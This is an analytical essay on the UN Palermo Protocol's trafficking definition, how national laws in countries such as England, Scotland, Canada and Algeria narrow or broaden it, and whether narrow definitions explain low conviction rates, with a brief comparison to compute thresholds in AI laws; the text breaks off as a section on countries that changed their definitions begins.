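# Narrow definitions and weak enforcement: what national trafficking laws under the Palermo Protocol suggest for AI laws

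## What does the Palermo Protocol define as trafficking, and what must states do with the definition?

Human trafficking, or trafficking in persons, is the crime of recruiting, moving or holding people to exploit them. The main treaty against it is the United Nations' *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (2000), commonly called the Palermo Protocol after the Sicilian city where it opened for signature that December. It supplements the Convention against Transnational Organized Crime (the parent convention), and only states that have joined the parent convention can join the Protocol. The Protocol took effect on 25 December 2003. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 185 parties to the Protocol and 194 to the parent convention as of 30 April 2026.

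Every party to the Protocol agrees to make trafficking a crime under its own law, and the Protocol sets out what that crime must cover. Some national laws cover less, and convictions are few almost everywhere. Legislators now writing laws on artificial intelligence also have to decide how much a definition should cover, so it matters to them whether the narrower trafficking laws explain the low number of convictions.

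### The three elements

Article 3(a) builds the crime out of an act, a means and a purpose. A prosecutor has to prove at least one item from each list:

- The act is what the trafficker does to the person: recruitment, transportation, transfer, harbouring or receipt.
- The means is how the trafficker does it: by threats, force or other coercion, by abduction, by fraud or deception, by abusing power or the victim's "position of vulnerability", or by a payment or benefit that wins the consent of someone who controls the victim.
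- The purpose is exploitation. This includes, "at a minimum", exploiting other people's prostitution and other sexual exploitation, forced labour or services, slavery and practices like it, servitude, and the removal of organs.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which looks after the treaty, gives its fullest commentary on these lists in its *Legislative Guide for the Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking* (2020). The guide is only advice, and interpreting the treaty is up to the states that joined it. The means go well beyond violence. A threat can be against a relative instead of the victim, and coercion includes blackmail. The negotiators explained in a note that abuse of vulnerability covers any situation in which the person "has no real and acceptable alternative but to submit". They deliberately kept that phrase broad to cover the subtler ways of getting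 someone into exploitation and keeping them there.

The purpose element is met if the trafficker intends or knows that somebody will exploit the victim. The exploitation need never happen, and the trafficker need not be the one who would profit from the victim's work. A recruiter who deceives someone into a forced-labour job has therefore committed the full crime even if the police intervene before the victim starts work.

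UNODC's *The international legal framework* (2019) uses a British police investigation, Operation Golf, as an example for students. In 2005 officers in London began looking into a steep rise in pickpocketing and other street crime, and found that children as young as six were committing much of it. Romanian police had a list of 1,017 missing children whom they feared traffickers had taken, and in 2007 the British found that 200 of them had been reported as offenders in the UK. According to the police, gangs approached desperate Roma parents in Romania, promised that a child would earn good money abroad, and charged a fee for taking the child, which the parents could not pay and so owed as a debt. Later the gangs would return, complain that the child was not earning enough, and take more children against more loans. Eventually the parents also went abroad to beg and steal, but they could not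 clear the debt.

UNODC does not sort these facts by element, but it is easy to do so for the parents, treated here as victims. The gang recruited and transported them (act). It deceived them about what the work would earn, then used their debt and poverty to keep them doing it (means). The aim was forced labour (purpose), which in international law covers any kind of work or service, including begging and crime. Investigators reported these facts, and a court would have to find them proved.

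### Consent, and the rule for children

The parents in Operation Golf had agreed to at least part of the arrangement. Under Article 3(b), that would not help the gang, because the victim's consent to the exploitation is irrelevant once the trafficker has used any of the listed means. The drafters feared that consent would otherwise be the first defence traffickers raised, since many victims agree to migrate, carry false papers or take a particular job, and learn the real conditions afterwards.

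The rule on consent is more limited than it may look. It makes the victim's consent irrelevant but, as UNODC points out, does not declare it void. In a sexual assault case, by contrast, consent is relevant because the prosecution has to prove that there was none. *The Annotated Guide to the Complete UN Trafficking Protocol* (Jordan, 2002) reproduces a note, added by the negotiators, that the accused keep their right to a full defence and that the burden of proof stays with the prosecution. Therefore, if an adult agreed to the work and the prosecutor cannot prove deception, coercion or another of the listed means, there is no trafficking under Article 3, however bad the work was.

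When the victim is a child, Article 3(c) counts any of the five acts as trafficking if the purpose is exploitation, even if none of the means was used. Article 3(d) defines a child as anyone under eighteen. The reasoning is that children lack the capacity to consent, so prosecutors don't need to prove force or deceit. In Operation Golf, it would be enough to show that the gang took the children to London to make them beg and steal, whatever it had told their parents.

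### What "at a minimum" does

The words "at a minimum" make the listed exploitative purposes the least that states must cover. According to the negotiating record, the wording was meant to let states go beyond the list and to let the Protocol cover forms of exploitation that nobody yet knew of. The United Nations' *Revised draft Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (July 2000) records suggestions to lengthen the list instead, by naming forced marriage, forced adoption, the sale of children and child pornography. Some delegations preferred the open wording because a long list would seem to exclude whatever it left out.

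UNODC found that states frequently add their own purposes, such as forced marriage, to the Protocol's list of forms of exploitation. The Protocol's list does not cover the removal of human tissues and cells, which delegations considered including alongside organs but decided against, or trade in an organ that has already been removed. The Protocol also does not define "exploitation" itself. UNODC therefore advises national legislators to set clear limits, partly because people must be able to know what is a crime and partly because poor working conditions are often a matter for labour law.

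### The duty to criminalise

Article 5 requires each party to criminalise the conduct in Article 3 when it is intentional. Parties must also criminalise acting as an accomplice, organising or directing others to commit the offence, and, where their legal systems allow, attempting it. They can choose whether to punish reckless or negligent trafficking too.

A state can meet the duty to criminalise trafficking with one offence or several, as long as together they cover the full range of Article 3. Most countries already punish kidnapping and assault, but separate laws against individual elements of trafficking are not enough, because the duty applies to the combination of act, means and purpose. A trafficker who recruits a worker by lying about a job, for example, may not have kidnapped or assaulted anyone.

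States need not copy the treaty's words, and UNODC advises against it, because diplomats wrote them for governments, not criminal courts. Jordan, a human rights lawyer who followed the negotiations, goes further and calls the definition unfit for a criminal code because it has too many elements for a prosecutor to prove. Jordan's replacement keeps the five acts but allows "any means", and limits the purposes to forced labour or services, slavery and similar practices, servitude and organ removal. This would make trafficking of an adult easier to prove than under Article 3. It would also drop sexual exploitation as a separate purpose, on the view that forced labour and slavery already cover coerced sex work, but a court might disagree. So two statutes aimed at the same conduct can cover different cases.

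National law may be broader than Article 3 but not narrower. A general provision in the parent convention, Article 34(3), permits stricter or more severe measures than the treaty requires. However, other states do not have to help investigate conduct that only the broader law forbids. A narrower definition breaches the treaty, but the treaty provides little enforcement. Gallagher (2015), in *Two Cheers for the Trafficking Protocol*, describes a supervisory working group that neither examines states' reports nor makes recommendations to individual states. Pressure to comply comes mostly from outside the Protocol, for instance from the Council of Europe's country visits and the US State Department's annual reports.

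### Movement, borders and Article 4

Article 3 does not require transport, although the word "trafficking" suggests it. Transportation is one of five listed acts, and a person can harbour or receive a victim who has not been moved. UNODC gives the examples of a family in bonded labour from one generation to the next, and of an ordinary workplace that turns coercive. There is also a practical reason not to require movement. While a victim is travelling, neither the victim nor a border guard may know the purpose of the journey. The exploitation usually shows only at the destination, so police who look mainly for movement will miss cases.

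Article 4 makes the question of borders harder. It applies the Protocol to offences that are "transnational in nature and involve an organized criminal group", and under the parent convention such a group has at least three members. Taken alone, this would seem to let a state confine its trafficking offence to cross-border gangs. Jordan gives the example of a husband and wife who bring a domestic worker from abroad and force her to work for little or no pay. The couple would not count as an organized criminal group because there are only two of them.

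Article 34(2) of the parent convention requires states to create certain offences in national law whether or not a border or an organised group is involved. Its list covers taking part in an organised criminal group, money laundering, corruption and obstruction of justice, but not trafficking. Trafficking is included through Article 1 of the Protocol, which applies the parent convention's provisions to the Protocol with the necessary changes. Jordan said in 2002 that this "arguably" settled the matter. UNODC has no doubts, and cites a negotiators' note to Article 34(2) that the two features are not elements of the offences. On this reading, Article 4 still matters when one state asks another for help, because the requesting state may have to show that the case was transnational and involved organised crime.

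Marika McAdam objects, in openDemocracy's *There's no human trafficking or migrant smuggling without organised crime*, that UNODC interprets the treaty as if Article 4 were not there. McAdam argues that this has let the meaning of trafficking expand to cover ordinary labour abuse, and has let prosecutors pursue low-level recruiters instead of the people above them. The drafting history gives this view some support. In July 2000 the draft still had "international" in brackets before "trafficking", and many delegations wanted to include it. But the final Article 3 omits the word, and Article 5 ties the duty to criminalise to Article 3, which doesn't mention borders or gangs. McAdam may well be right about the treaty's purpose, but UNODC has the stronger argument about what a national offence must contain.

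### Why states wanted one definition, and what they disputed

Several earlier treaties had used the word "trafficking", but none had defined it. Gallagher argues that this made it nearly impossible to set real obligations or hold a state to them. The negotiators also had practical reasons for wanting a shared definition. If countries have similar offences, their police and courts can more easily extradite suspects and share evidence. The negotiators also hoped that countries could compare their figures if they counted the same thing, which fits the call in Article 28(2) of the United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime for common definitions and methods in the study of organised crime.

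The talks began from an Argentine proposal for a treaty on trafficking in minors. A committee open to all UN members met eleven times in Vienna between January 1999 and October 2000, and during that time the General Assembly widened the subject from women and children to all persons. Consent was among the hardest points. Most delegations agreed that it should not matter, but several feared that mentioning it at all would imply that a person could consent to force or fraud. Argentina proposed dropping means such as force or fraud from the definition and defining trafficking as the transfer of people for exploitation "with or without their consent". Delegations also argued over whether "servitude" added anything to "slavery", and whether mere "inducement", which the final text leaves out, should count as a means.

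The longest dispute was about prostitution. By Jordan's account, a few delegations and campaign groups held that all adult prostitution is trafficking, and the debate took a year. Jordan belonged to a coalition on the other side, so this account is partisan, but the outcome is on record. The Protocol leaves "sexual exploitation" and "exploitation of the prostitution of others" undefined, and each state may keep its own prostitution laws. This vagueness made agreement possible, but Gallagher thinks it had serious drawbacks. States have since stretched the definition to include commercial surrogacy and unethical adoptions, and may divert effort from the worst forms of exploitation to easier cases. According to UNODC, some fear a definition so wide that it covers conduct not serious enough to be called trafficking, while others fear one so narrow that police and prosecutors cannot act on conduct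 that is serious enough.

### Coverage tests and training compute

Both camps are arguing about a coverage test, the part of a law that decides whether a person, system or event falls under it. A coverage test is under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that lawmakers meant to reach, and over-inclusive if it covers cases they did not mean to reach. A law that defined trafficking as any travel abroad for sex work would be both, because it would cover a woman who went freely and exclude a bonded farmhand who never left his village.

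AI laws often have to classify models instead of conduct. Several do this by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount above which a law applies or presumes risk, such as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in some US state laws. Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, which is hard to measure in advance.

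## Where do national trafficking laws depart from the Protocol?

By the fullest count so far, about one national trafficking law in six covers less than Article 3 in a basic way. Silver (2021), in *Twenty Years After the Passage of the Palermo Protocol*, compared more than 300 laws from 188 countries and territories with the Protocol's definition, as the laws stood on 31 March 2021. Soumya Silver is a lawyer in the US State Department's anti-trafficking office, which presses governments to change such laws, but the article gives her own views. She found three recurring departures from Article 3:

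| Departure | Number | Countries and territories | Compared with Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors must prove a means even when the victim is a child | 20 | Algeria, Bhutan, Bolivia, Brazil, Burma, Cameroon, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Equatorial Guinea, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Iran, Iraq, Liberia, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Venezuela, Vietnam, Zambia | Narrower |
| Prosecutors must prove movement | 11 | Australia, Fiji, Hong Kong, Libya, Maldives, Panama, South Korea, South Sudan, Tonga, United Kingdom, Zimbabwe | Narrower |
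| Prosecutors need not prove a means for any victim | 22 | Americas: Argentina, Canada, Colombia, Cuba, El Salvador, Guatemala, Nicaragua, Panama, Paraguay, Uruguay. Europe: Belgium, Luxembourg, Russia, Slovenia, Switzerland. Elsewhere: Gabon, Israel, Kazakhstan, Mozambique, Nepal, Tonga, Uzbekistan | Broader |

The two narrower groups do not overlap, so together they contain 31 of the 188 countries and territories. Panama and Tonga require movement but no means, so their laws are narrower than Article 3 on the first point and broader on the second. The laws of 137 countries and territories have none of the three departures.

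Not all of the 31 narrower laws breach the treaty. Bhutan, Iran, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan and Tonga had not joined the Protocol when Silver wrote, and in other countries separate offences may cover what the trafficking law leaves out. The State Department judged in 2021 that at least 155 countries had criminalised all forms of trafficking.

The count is also current only to March 2021, Silver's cut-off date. Hungary entered the first group in July 2020 and Comoros left it in February 2021, so some of the other entries have probably changed since the cut-off.

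### Laws that require a means for child victims

Article 3(c) of the Protocol does not require proof of the means when the victim is under eighteen. Eighteen of the 20 countries leave that rule out and apply the adult definition to everyone. Under Algeria's penal code, for example, a man who recruits a sixteen-year-old into prostitution is a trafficker only if he used force, fraud or another listed means. The Algerian list includes abuse of vulnerability, so a prosecutor could argue that any child is vulnerable, but would still have to prove the abuse. Bhutan has a separate offence of child trafficking, but it also requires proof of the means. Vietnam drops the requirement only for children under sixteen, so its law treats sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds as adults.

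Silver thinks most of these gaps are drafting mistakes. Many of the same countries have child-protection or labour laws that punish the same conduct without requiring a means, which would be odd if legislators had meant to leave it unpunished. These laws can serve as fallback offences, which let prosecutors charge conduct that the main definition leaves out.

Silver says that at least eleven of the 20 countries have such laws, but only nine of the countries named in her supporting note qualify. The other two are Comoros, which had already corrected its law, and Nepal, which is not among the 20. The note mostly cites the trafficking laws themselves, so it is hard to judge how much the other laws cover except where she quotes them.

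In 2003, the Dominican Republic passed a trafficking law and a child-protection code. The trafficking law requires a means, such as force or deception, for every victim, including children. The code requires no means and punishes anyone who offers, delivers or accepts a child for sexual exploitation, forced labour or the sale of organs. That covers a lot of child trafficking, but the provision is about handing a child over for payment, so it may not cover a farmer who recruits a boy directly for forced labour.

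Burma's fallback law looks more complete. Its 2005 trafficking law requires a means, but its 2019 Child Rights Law forbids subjecting children to sexual exploitation or forced labour, and selling or receiving them for either purpose, even if the child consents. The government had drafted a replacement for the 2005 law, but the draft was still pending when Silver wrote.

The best evidence for the drafting-error explanation comes from Hungary and Ecuador. Neither country used to require a means for any victim, so both had laws broader than Article 3. European and American regional bodies had urged countries with such laws to move closer to the international definition. Hungary and Ecuador then added a means requirement without exempting children, which made their laws narrower than Article 3 for child victims. Silver welcomes the addition of the means requirement, but the old laws were better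 for children.

Silver argues that the narrow definition does harm even where a fallback exists, because officials may not recognise the child as a trafficking victim and so may not offer the services victims are due. This is plausible, but she gives no figures for how often it happens.

### Laws that require movement

Most of the eleven laws that require movement do not require anyone to cross a border. Panama's offence, for instance, covers moving people into, out of or within the country. These laws still do not cover people who are exploited where they already live or work.

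Silver found several reasons for the requirement. Some of the eleven countries have no dedicated trafficking law and rely on a patchwork of overlapping offences. Others wrote their laws when many people assumed that trafficking meant transport, and have not revised them. A few, including the United Kingdom, adopted the requirement deliberately.

Zimbabwe's 2014 law departs far from the Protocol's definition. As Silver quotes it, the main offence is transporting a person by force, deception or similar means, or transporting a willing person "for an unlawful purpose". The first half does not mention exploitation. Other clauses punish people who recruit or harbour someone, but only if they know or suspect that the person is being trafficked or is likely to be, so these offences also depend on transport. Taken literally, the offence covers a kidnapper who never meant to exploit anyone but not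 an employer who enslaves a neighbour without transporting them.

### Laws that require no means

Most countries that dropped the means requirement for adults did so deliberately. Coercion is often the hardest part of a trafficking case to prove, especially when the trafficker relied on psychological pressure and the victim is afraid to testify. Israel's justice ministry said in 2006 that it had left out the means to make the offence easier to prove, and had avoided a long list of specific acts because "too many words often creates classifications which allow evasion". Belgium gave a similar reason to the Council of Europe's monitoring group.

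Silver found that 15 of the 22 laws still treat the means as a reason for a heavier sentence. In Luxembourg the basic offence carries three to five years in prison, and force, fraud or abuse of vulnerability raises that to between five and ten. Mozambique's 2008 law sets a term of 16 to 20 years whatever the means.

Silver accepts that these laws satisfy the Protocol but still considers the lack of a means element a flaw. UNODC and the Organization of American States also recommend the full three-part definition. Ten of the 22 countries are in the Americas. Costa Rica rewrote its definition within two months of the Organization of American States' appeal in March 2018, adding the means element and extending a definition that had required movement to cover housing and hiding a victim as well.

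### Limits that the count leaves out

Silver's three categories concern the means and movement, but several of the laws she reproduces are narrow in other ways. They cover only some purposes, protect only some victims or recognise only some kinds of coercion.

Hong Kong's trafficking offence covers bringing a person into or out of the territory for prostitution, but not forced labour, servitude or organ removal. Libya's applies to anyone who forces a woman to go abroad knowing that she will be exploited in prostitution, with a similar rule for minors, so it does not protect a man forced to work on a building site. South Sudan's covers taking people out of the country "for sale or immoral purposes". Silver puts all three on the movement list and notes that some laws also require a border crossing, but she does not count the limits on purpose or sex. Venezuela's trafficking offence is in a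 law on women's right to a life free from violence, which suggests it may also exclude men.

Mozambique is on the broader list because its law requires no means. However, the purposes in its main trafficking article are prostitution, forced labour, slavery and servitude, and do not include organ removal, which is in Article 3 of the Protocol. Vietnam's offence of trafficking adults lists fewer means than the Protocol: violence, threats, deception and "other tricks". A trafficker who only takes advantage of a person's poverty or illness may not have used any of them.

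Canada has a different kind of limit, one that Article 3 does not contain. It requires no means, but in 2021 its Criminal Code counted labour or services as exploitation only if the accused's conduct could reasonably be expected to make the person believe that refusing would threaten their safety or the safety of someone they knew.

A full count of narrower laws would therefore exceed 31, although nobody seems to have made one. It would add some countries that Silver classes as broader.

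### Why an earlier study was gloomier

Silver celebrates how much agreement there is. Seven years earlier, Jean Allain, a professor of international law, had surveyed national trafficking laws in *No Effective Trafficking Definition Exists* (2014) and concluded that no two definitions were identical. By Allain's count, less than a handful of the 157 parties had criminalised trafficking as international law defines it.

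Silver and Allain disagree mostly about what counts as a departure. Silver checks laws for three specific faults and allows countries to add to the Protocol's list of exploitative purposes. Allain checks whether laws match the Protocol, and most of the differences he found are additions to that list. Nine of the countries he cites had added begging, ten had added forced or servile marriage, and thirteen had added illegal adoption. Azerbaijan had added biomedical research on a person, and Bulgaria had added "debauchery". Moldova's list was the longest, and included surrogacy, use in armed conflict and a final clause covering any compelled activity that violates fundamental rights.

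A law that copies Article 3 can still differ from it, because legislators also have to define its terms. The Bahamas reproduced the Protocol's text but defined sexual exploitation to include any sexual activity that results from the effects of narcotic drugs. Allain points out that two people who share an ecstasy tablet in a bar and go home together might both meet the Bahamian definition of trafficking.

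None of these differences makes a law narrower than the Protocol. If anything, Allain's survey supports Silver on that point, since most of the variation he found comes from laws that cover more than the Protocol does. Allain worries about cooperation between countries. A country normally extradites a suspect only if the alleged conduct is a crime in both places, so two countries with different trafficking laws may be unable to help each other.

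Allain gives the example of a Kenyan who takes someone to Moldova and forces them to marry. Kenya treats forced marriage as a purpose of trafficking and, he says, Moldova does not, so Moldova would have no duty under its trafficking law to help. The example is not very convincing, because the final clause of Moldova's list of purposes might well cover forced marriage. Allain also quotes the American rule on extradition, which doesn't require the two countries' offences to share a name or scope, as long as the particular act is criminal in both. Under that rule, a fallback offence would often be enough. The problem does arise when one country permits the conduct altogether, such as helping a willing adult to travel for sex work.

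Allain describes a case from the United Kingdom, where the national offence was broader than the Protocol's definition. In 2012 a Belfast court sentenced Matyas Pis for trafficking two Hungarian women. He had recruited them, booked their flights, met them at Dublin airport and driven them to a flat in Belfast. The prosecution did not allege that he had coerced them. The British sex-trafficking offence required no force or deception, so he was guilty, but his conduct would not have been trafficking under Article 3 of the Protocol.

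Allain and Silver also understand the act element differently. Allain summarises it as moving a person, and found that the UK's separate offence of trafficking for labour, which depended on travel, was in line with the Protocol. Silver lists the law that replaced that offence as too narrow, and the treaty's text supports Silver's reading over Allain's.

### How England kept the travel requirement and Scotland dropped it

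The travel requirement in England and Wales came partly from immigration law. A 2004 asylum and immigration act made it a crime to arrange the arrival, internal travel or departure of a "passenger" in order to exploit that person, and the Sexual Offences Act 2003 made it a crime to move people for sexual exploitation. The *Modern Slavery Act 2015* merged these offences. According to the Home Office's notes to the act, the purpose was to consolidate and clarify existing offences.

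Under section 2 of the *Modern Slavery Act 2015*, a person commits human trafficking by arranging or facilitating someone's travel "with a view to" that person being exploited. The section includes all five acts from Article 3, but only as ways of arranging travel. Recruiting a worker in order to exploit her is therefore an offence under this section only if the recruitment helps to arrange her travel.

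Several members of Parliament objected to the travel requirement in September 2014, while a committee was examining the bill. Fiona Mactaggart, a Labour member, called it a fundamental misconception that was in none of the international definitions. Diana Johnson, also Labour, told the committee that "a person can be trafficked in one place". Mark Durkan, from Northern Ireland, was more concerned about evidence. He argued that a test based on who had arranged the journey was too weak to show who belonged to the chain of traffickers. The critics proposed replacing the clause with language from the Protocol.

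Karen Bradley, the Home Office minister, refused. "Trafficking, by common sense and any definition, involves movement," she said, adding that the treaty itself required travel and that British law fully met the country's international obligations. She was wrong about the treaty, but her claim about obligations is easier to defend, because section 1 of the same act makes it a crime to hold someone in slavery or servitude or to require forced labour, whether or not the victim travels. Silver accepts that prosecutors could use section 1 for trafficking without movement. However, section 1 does not specifically cover organ removal, and it covers sexual exploitation only when it amounts to slavery, servitude or forced labour. Prosecutors would need other laws on organs and sexual offences for the remaining cases. The bill became law on 26 March 2015 with the travel requirement intact.

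Scotland makes its own criminal law and was drafting a trafficking bill at about the same time. Its government also set out to consolidate older offences, and at first planned to use the English definition. Many witnesses told the Scottish Parliament's Justice Committee that the emphasis on travel was a mistake, and the committee asked ministers to reconsider it. In June 2015 the justice secretary agreed that the focus on travel was "unhelpful and unnecessary" and brought amendments to remove it. The *Human Trafficking and Exploitation (Scotland) Act 2015* received Royal Assent on 4 November.

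Section 1 of the *Human Trafficking and Exploitation (Scotland) Act 2015* instead lists "relevant actions", including recruiting, transporting, harbouring and taking control of a person, and any one of them is enough if the aim is exploitation. The Scottish Government's *Human trafficking and exploitation strategy* confirms that the victim does not have to have been moved, and adds that the offence does not always require coercion. The Scottish offence is therefore no narrower than Article 3 on movement, and it is broader on the means.

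Both governments began with much the same definition and received much the same criticism within a year of each other. Their treaty obligations were identical, so ministers' judgement made the difference. Silver's entry for the United Kingdom describes England and Wales as well as Northern Ireland, whose offence uses similar travel wording, but it does not describe Scotland.

In England and Wales, section 2 still required travel in August 2026. The UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, which went to the House of Lords in 2026, has a part on modern slavery. Its clause headings cover court orders against suspected traffickers, the identification of victims and company reports on slavery, but not the definition of the offence. According to Freedom United's *Scammed migrant worker pushes UK to change modern slavery policy* (November 2026), a campaign group's summary of a newspaper report,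 the Home Office has also agreed to recognise the financial exploitation of migrant workers as modern slavery. That appears to be a change in policy towards victims, which would leave the travel requirement in place.

### One case under five definitions

Suppose a thirty-year-old woman lives in the town where she was born. The owner of a laundry on her street offers her a job at a good wage, intending to make her work for nothing. He doesn't pay her for months, tells her she owes him for her training, and threatens to report her to the police for theft if she leaves. She sleeps at home throughout and walks to work.

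Under Article 3, the owner's conduct is trafficking, provided a court agrees that the debt and the threat made the labour forced. He recruited her (act), deceived her about the wage and later coerced her (means), and did so to obtain forced labour (purpose). The offence was complete when he recruited her by deception for that purpose, before she did any work.

This is also trafficking in **Scotland**, because recruitment is a relevant action and section 3 of the Scottish Act counts forced labour as exploitation. The prosecutor does not have to prove the deception as a separate element, although doing so would help show what the owner intended. The Scottish Government's guide to the Act explains that the offence does not require travel.

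The result is the same in Belgium. Belgian law requires an act and an exploitative purpose. Here the recruitment is the act and the forced labour is the purpose. If the prosecutor can also prove the deception, the owner faces a heavier sentence.

In England, the owner is not guilty of human trafficking under section 2, because he did not arrange any travel. He is probably guilty under section 1, because he knowingly required her to perform forced labour. A court may consider the deception when deciding whether the labour was forced. Both offences carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, so the narrow definition of trafficking mainly affects which offence he is convicted of.

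The travel requirement matters more for other people in the case. Suppose a neighbour recruited her for a fee, knowing what the owner planned, and the police stepped in the day before her first shift. The neighbour is a trafficker under Article 3, and also under Scottish and Belgian law. In English law, section 1 does not apply directly because nobody has yet held her in servitude or made her work, and section 2 does not apply because no travel was involved. The prosecutor would have to rely on general rules about attempts and conspiracy. If the job had been in the next town and the neighbour had arranged the bus, section 2 would apply.

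**Canada.** The Canadian offence requires neither travel nor a means, so recruitment for exploitation would be enough. But under the Criminal Code as it stood in 2021, this might not count as exploitation. The owner threatened the woman's money and reputation, and a court would have to decide whether that could reasonably have made her fear for her safety. A threat to have her brother beaten would clearly have qualified. Without such a threat, he might be acquitted of trafficking, although Silver lists Canada's law among those broader than Article 3.

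## Do narrower trafficking definitions lead to fewer prosecutions?

A prosecutor cannot charge someone with trafficking for conduct that the trafficking law leaves out, so a narrower definition must rule out some cases. It is much harder to say how many, but the evidence suggests that narrow definitions reduce convictions far less than other factors do. Almost all of that evidence is indirect, because researchers have mostly studied whether a country has a trafficking law rather than what the law covers.

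### How many convictions there are

Two organisations count trafficking cases worldwide. UNODC collects statistics from governments for its *Global Report on Trafficking in Persons*. The US State Department compiles its annual *Trafficking in Persons Report* using information that American embassies gather from officials, charities, journalists and survivors.

UNODC's *Global Report on Trafficking in Persons 2024* counts 74,785 detected victims in 2022. Detections had risen 25% since 2019, but convictions fell by 28% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and in 2022 were still 2% below their 2019 level. The conviction trend is based on the 92 countries and territories that reported figures throughout the period.

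UNODC released the 2026 edition on 30 November 2026. Global Issues' *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026) reports that countries detected about as many victims in 2024 as in 2022, but convictions rose by 24%. UNODC takes the rise as a sign that national authorities have become better at finding and prosecuting traffickers. The figures come from 152 countries, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN report* (2026), which reprints UNODC's press release.

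The State Department also counts prosecutions. According to USGLC, a coalition that lobbies for American foreign aid, the department's worldwide total rose from 9,460 in 2013 to 18,774 in 2023. USGLC credits the department's anti-trafficking office with the increase. However, about nine-tenths of the increase had happened by 2017, when the department counted 17,880 prosecutions, according to a UNODC teaching module. The department counted 7,045 convictions in 2017, down from 9,072 the year before.

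The U.S. Department of State released the newest edition of its report on 8 October 2026 (*Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report*, 2026). Readers may need to treat the report's recent counts more cautiously than the older ones. The U.S. Committee for Refugees and Immigrants, an aid organisation, cites media reports that the team writing the report has shrunk from 31 people to nine.

UNODC counted about 6,800 convicted traffickers from 2012 to 2014 combined, fewer than the State Department counted in 2017 alone. Growth in convictions can't account for most of that gap, so the two organisations must be receiving reports of different cases or counting them differently. Following either series over time is safer than comparing the two.

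On either count, convictions are few. Some gap between the number of victims and the number of convictions is expected, because one trafficker may exploit many people and a trial may end years after the police found the victim. The gap remains wide even after a generous allowance for both. AIM's *The 2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2025), an anti-trafficking charity's summary of last year's American report, describes such a gap even in a record year for labour-trafficking convictions.

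### Many more laws, not many more convictions

Convictions did not rise sharply as countries adopted the Protocol's definition, which suggests that missing or narrow laws were not the main obstacle. UNODC counted 33 countries that criminalised most forms of trafficking in 2003 and 158 in 2016, but found that the average number of convictions remained low. About 16% of countries recorded no convictions between 2007 and 2010, compared with about 15% between 2010 and 2012 and nearly 15% between 2012 and 2014. This share barely changed even though dozens of countries passed or widened laws over those years.

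Trafficking laws may take time to produce convictions. UNODC (2016) found that countries whose trafficking laws had been in force for longer recorded more convictions on average. Police and prosecutors may need years to learn a new offence, so a count taken soon after a reform could understate its effect. But the countries that legislated early may also have been richer or more determined to act, and so might have convicted more people whatever their laws covered. The correlation is also with a law's age rather than its breadth, and an old law can be narrow.

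Africa provides the most useful version of this evidence, because UNODC has tracked there whether each law covers most forms of trafficking or only some. Its figures for 49 African countries are:

| Year | Offence covers most or all forms | Offence covers only some forms | No specific offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2 | 6 | 41 |
| 2008 | 11 | 14 | 24 |
| 2012 | 26 | 11 | 12 |
| 2016 | 38 | 7 | 4 |
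| 2018 | 41 | 5 | 3 |
| 2024 | 42 | 6 | 1 |

Convictions reported by African countries quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. *Reinforcing the criminal justice response to trafficking in persons* (2025), a policy text on a campaign blog, links this rise to new legislation. It also lists other possible reasons for changes across regions, such as how complex the cases are and how well practitioners can build them.

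The timing is consistent with a delayed effect of legislation. By 2016, 38 of the 49 countries had a broad law, and only four more had one by 2024, so convictions rose mostly after most of these laws were passed. But the timing is equally consistent with other explanations, including more money and training for police. Convictions also rose from a very low level, from about 75 in all of sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 to about 140 in 2022, so a few busy courts could account for much of the increase.

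The number of trafficking convictions can vary widely under one law, as it has in Nigeria since the country passed its current trafficking act in 2015. Nigeria recorded 21 convictions in 2017, then 50, 25, 51 and 29 from 2018 to 2021, and 79 in 2022, according to UNODC. A researcher who compared only 2017 with 2022 would see a near-fourfold rise and might credit it to any reform made in between.

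Many African cases also fail after the authorities have recognised them as trafficking. The number of people convicted across the continent in 2022 was 10% of the number investigated in 2020. Since officials had opened trafficking investigations, the other cases usually did not fail because the law left the conduct out entirely. The definition could still have mattered at trial if prosecutors could not prove one of its elements.

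### Convictions change when definitions do not

Worldwide, detections of trafficking victims rose by 25% between 2019 and 2022 while convictions fell by 2%, so convictions per detected victim fell by about 22%. Over the next two years, detections stayed level and convictions rose by 24%, which brought the ratio almost back to its 2019 level. This calculation is rough because the figures cover different groups of countries and some of the 2024 convictions must concern victims detected earlier. Still, there was no worldwide narrowing of trafficking laws in 2020 or widening in 2023 that could explain these changes.

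UNODC found that convictions in 2022 were 79% above their 2019 level in sub-Saharan Africa and 33% above it in western and southern Europe. They were 30% below it in East Asia and the Pacific and 28% below it in North America, although neither the United States nor Canada had narrowed its definition. American sex-trafficking prosecutions fell again in 2026, with no change in the offence. The Straits Times' *Trump promised a sex-trafficking crackdown. His Justice Department hasn't delivered* (2026), a Reuters investigation, attributes this fall to causes such as staff shortages and funding cuts.

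Forced labour and sexual exploitation both fall under Article 3, and most national laws cover both. In UNODC's data for 2022, forced labour accounted for 42% of detected victims whose form of exploitation was known, but only 17% of convictions. Sexual exploitation accounted for 36% of these victims and 72% of convictions.

These percentages are based on about 65,300 victims and 4,000 convicted people. They imply roughly 12 convictions for every 100 victims of sexual exploitation and between two and three for every 100 victims of forced labour. The true ratio could be somewhat different because some countries report only victims or only convictions. Labour cases may also have more victims per trafficker. But a difference of about five to one is too large to dismiss as a reporting problem.

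Narrow definitions may partly explain why labour trafficking is prosecuted less often than sex trafficking. Hong Kong's trafficking offence leaves out forced labour, and Canada's fear-for-safety test is probably easier to meet in a violent brothel than on a farm where the employer controls workers through debt. UNODC's explanation is that labour cases are often more complex to prosecute. Its analysis of court records found that they typically take about a year longer to end in conviction.

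### Countries that changed their definitions

Comparing prosecutions before and after a country changes its definition is a more direct test than comparing different countries, because the country's courts, police and economy stay much the same. But legislatures seldom change the definition alone, so its effect is hard to isolate.

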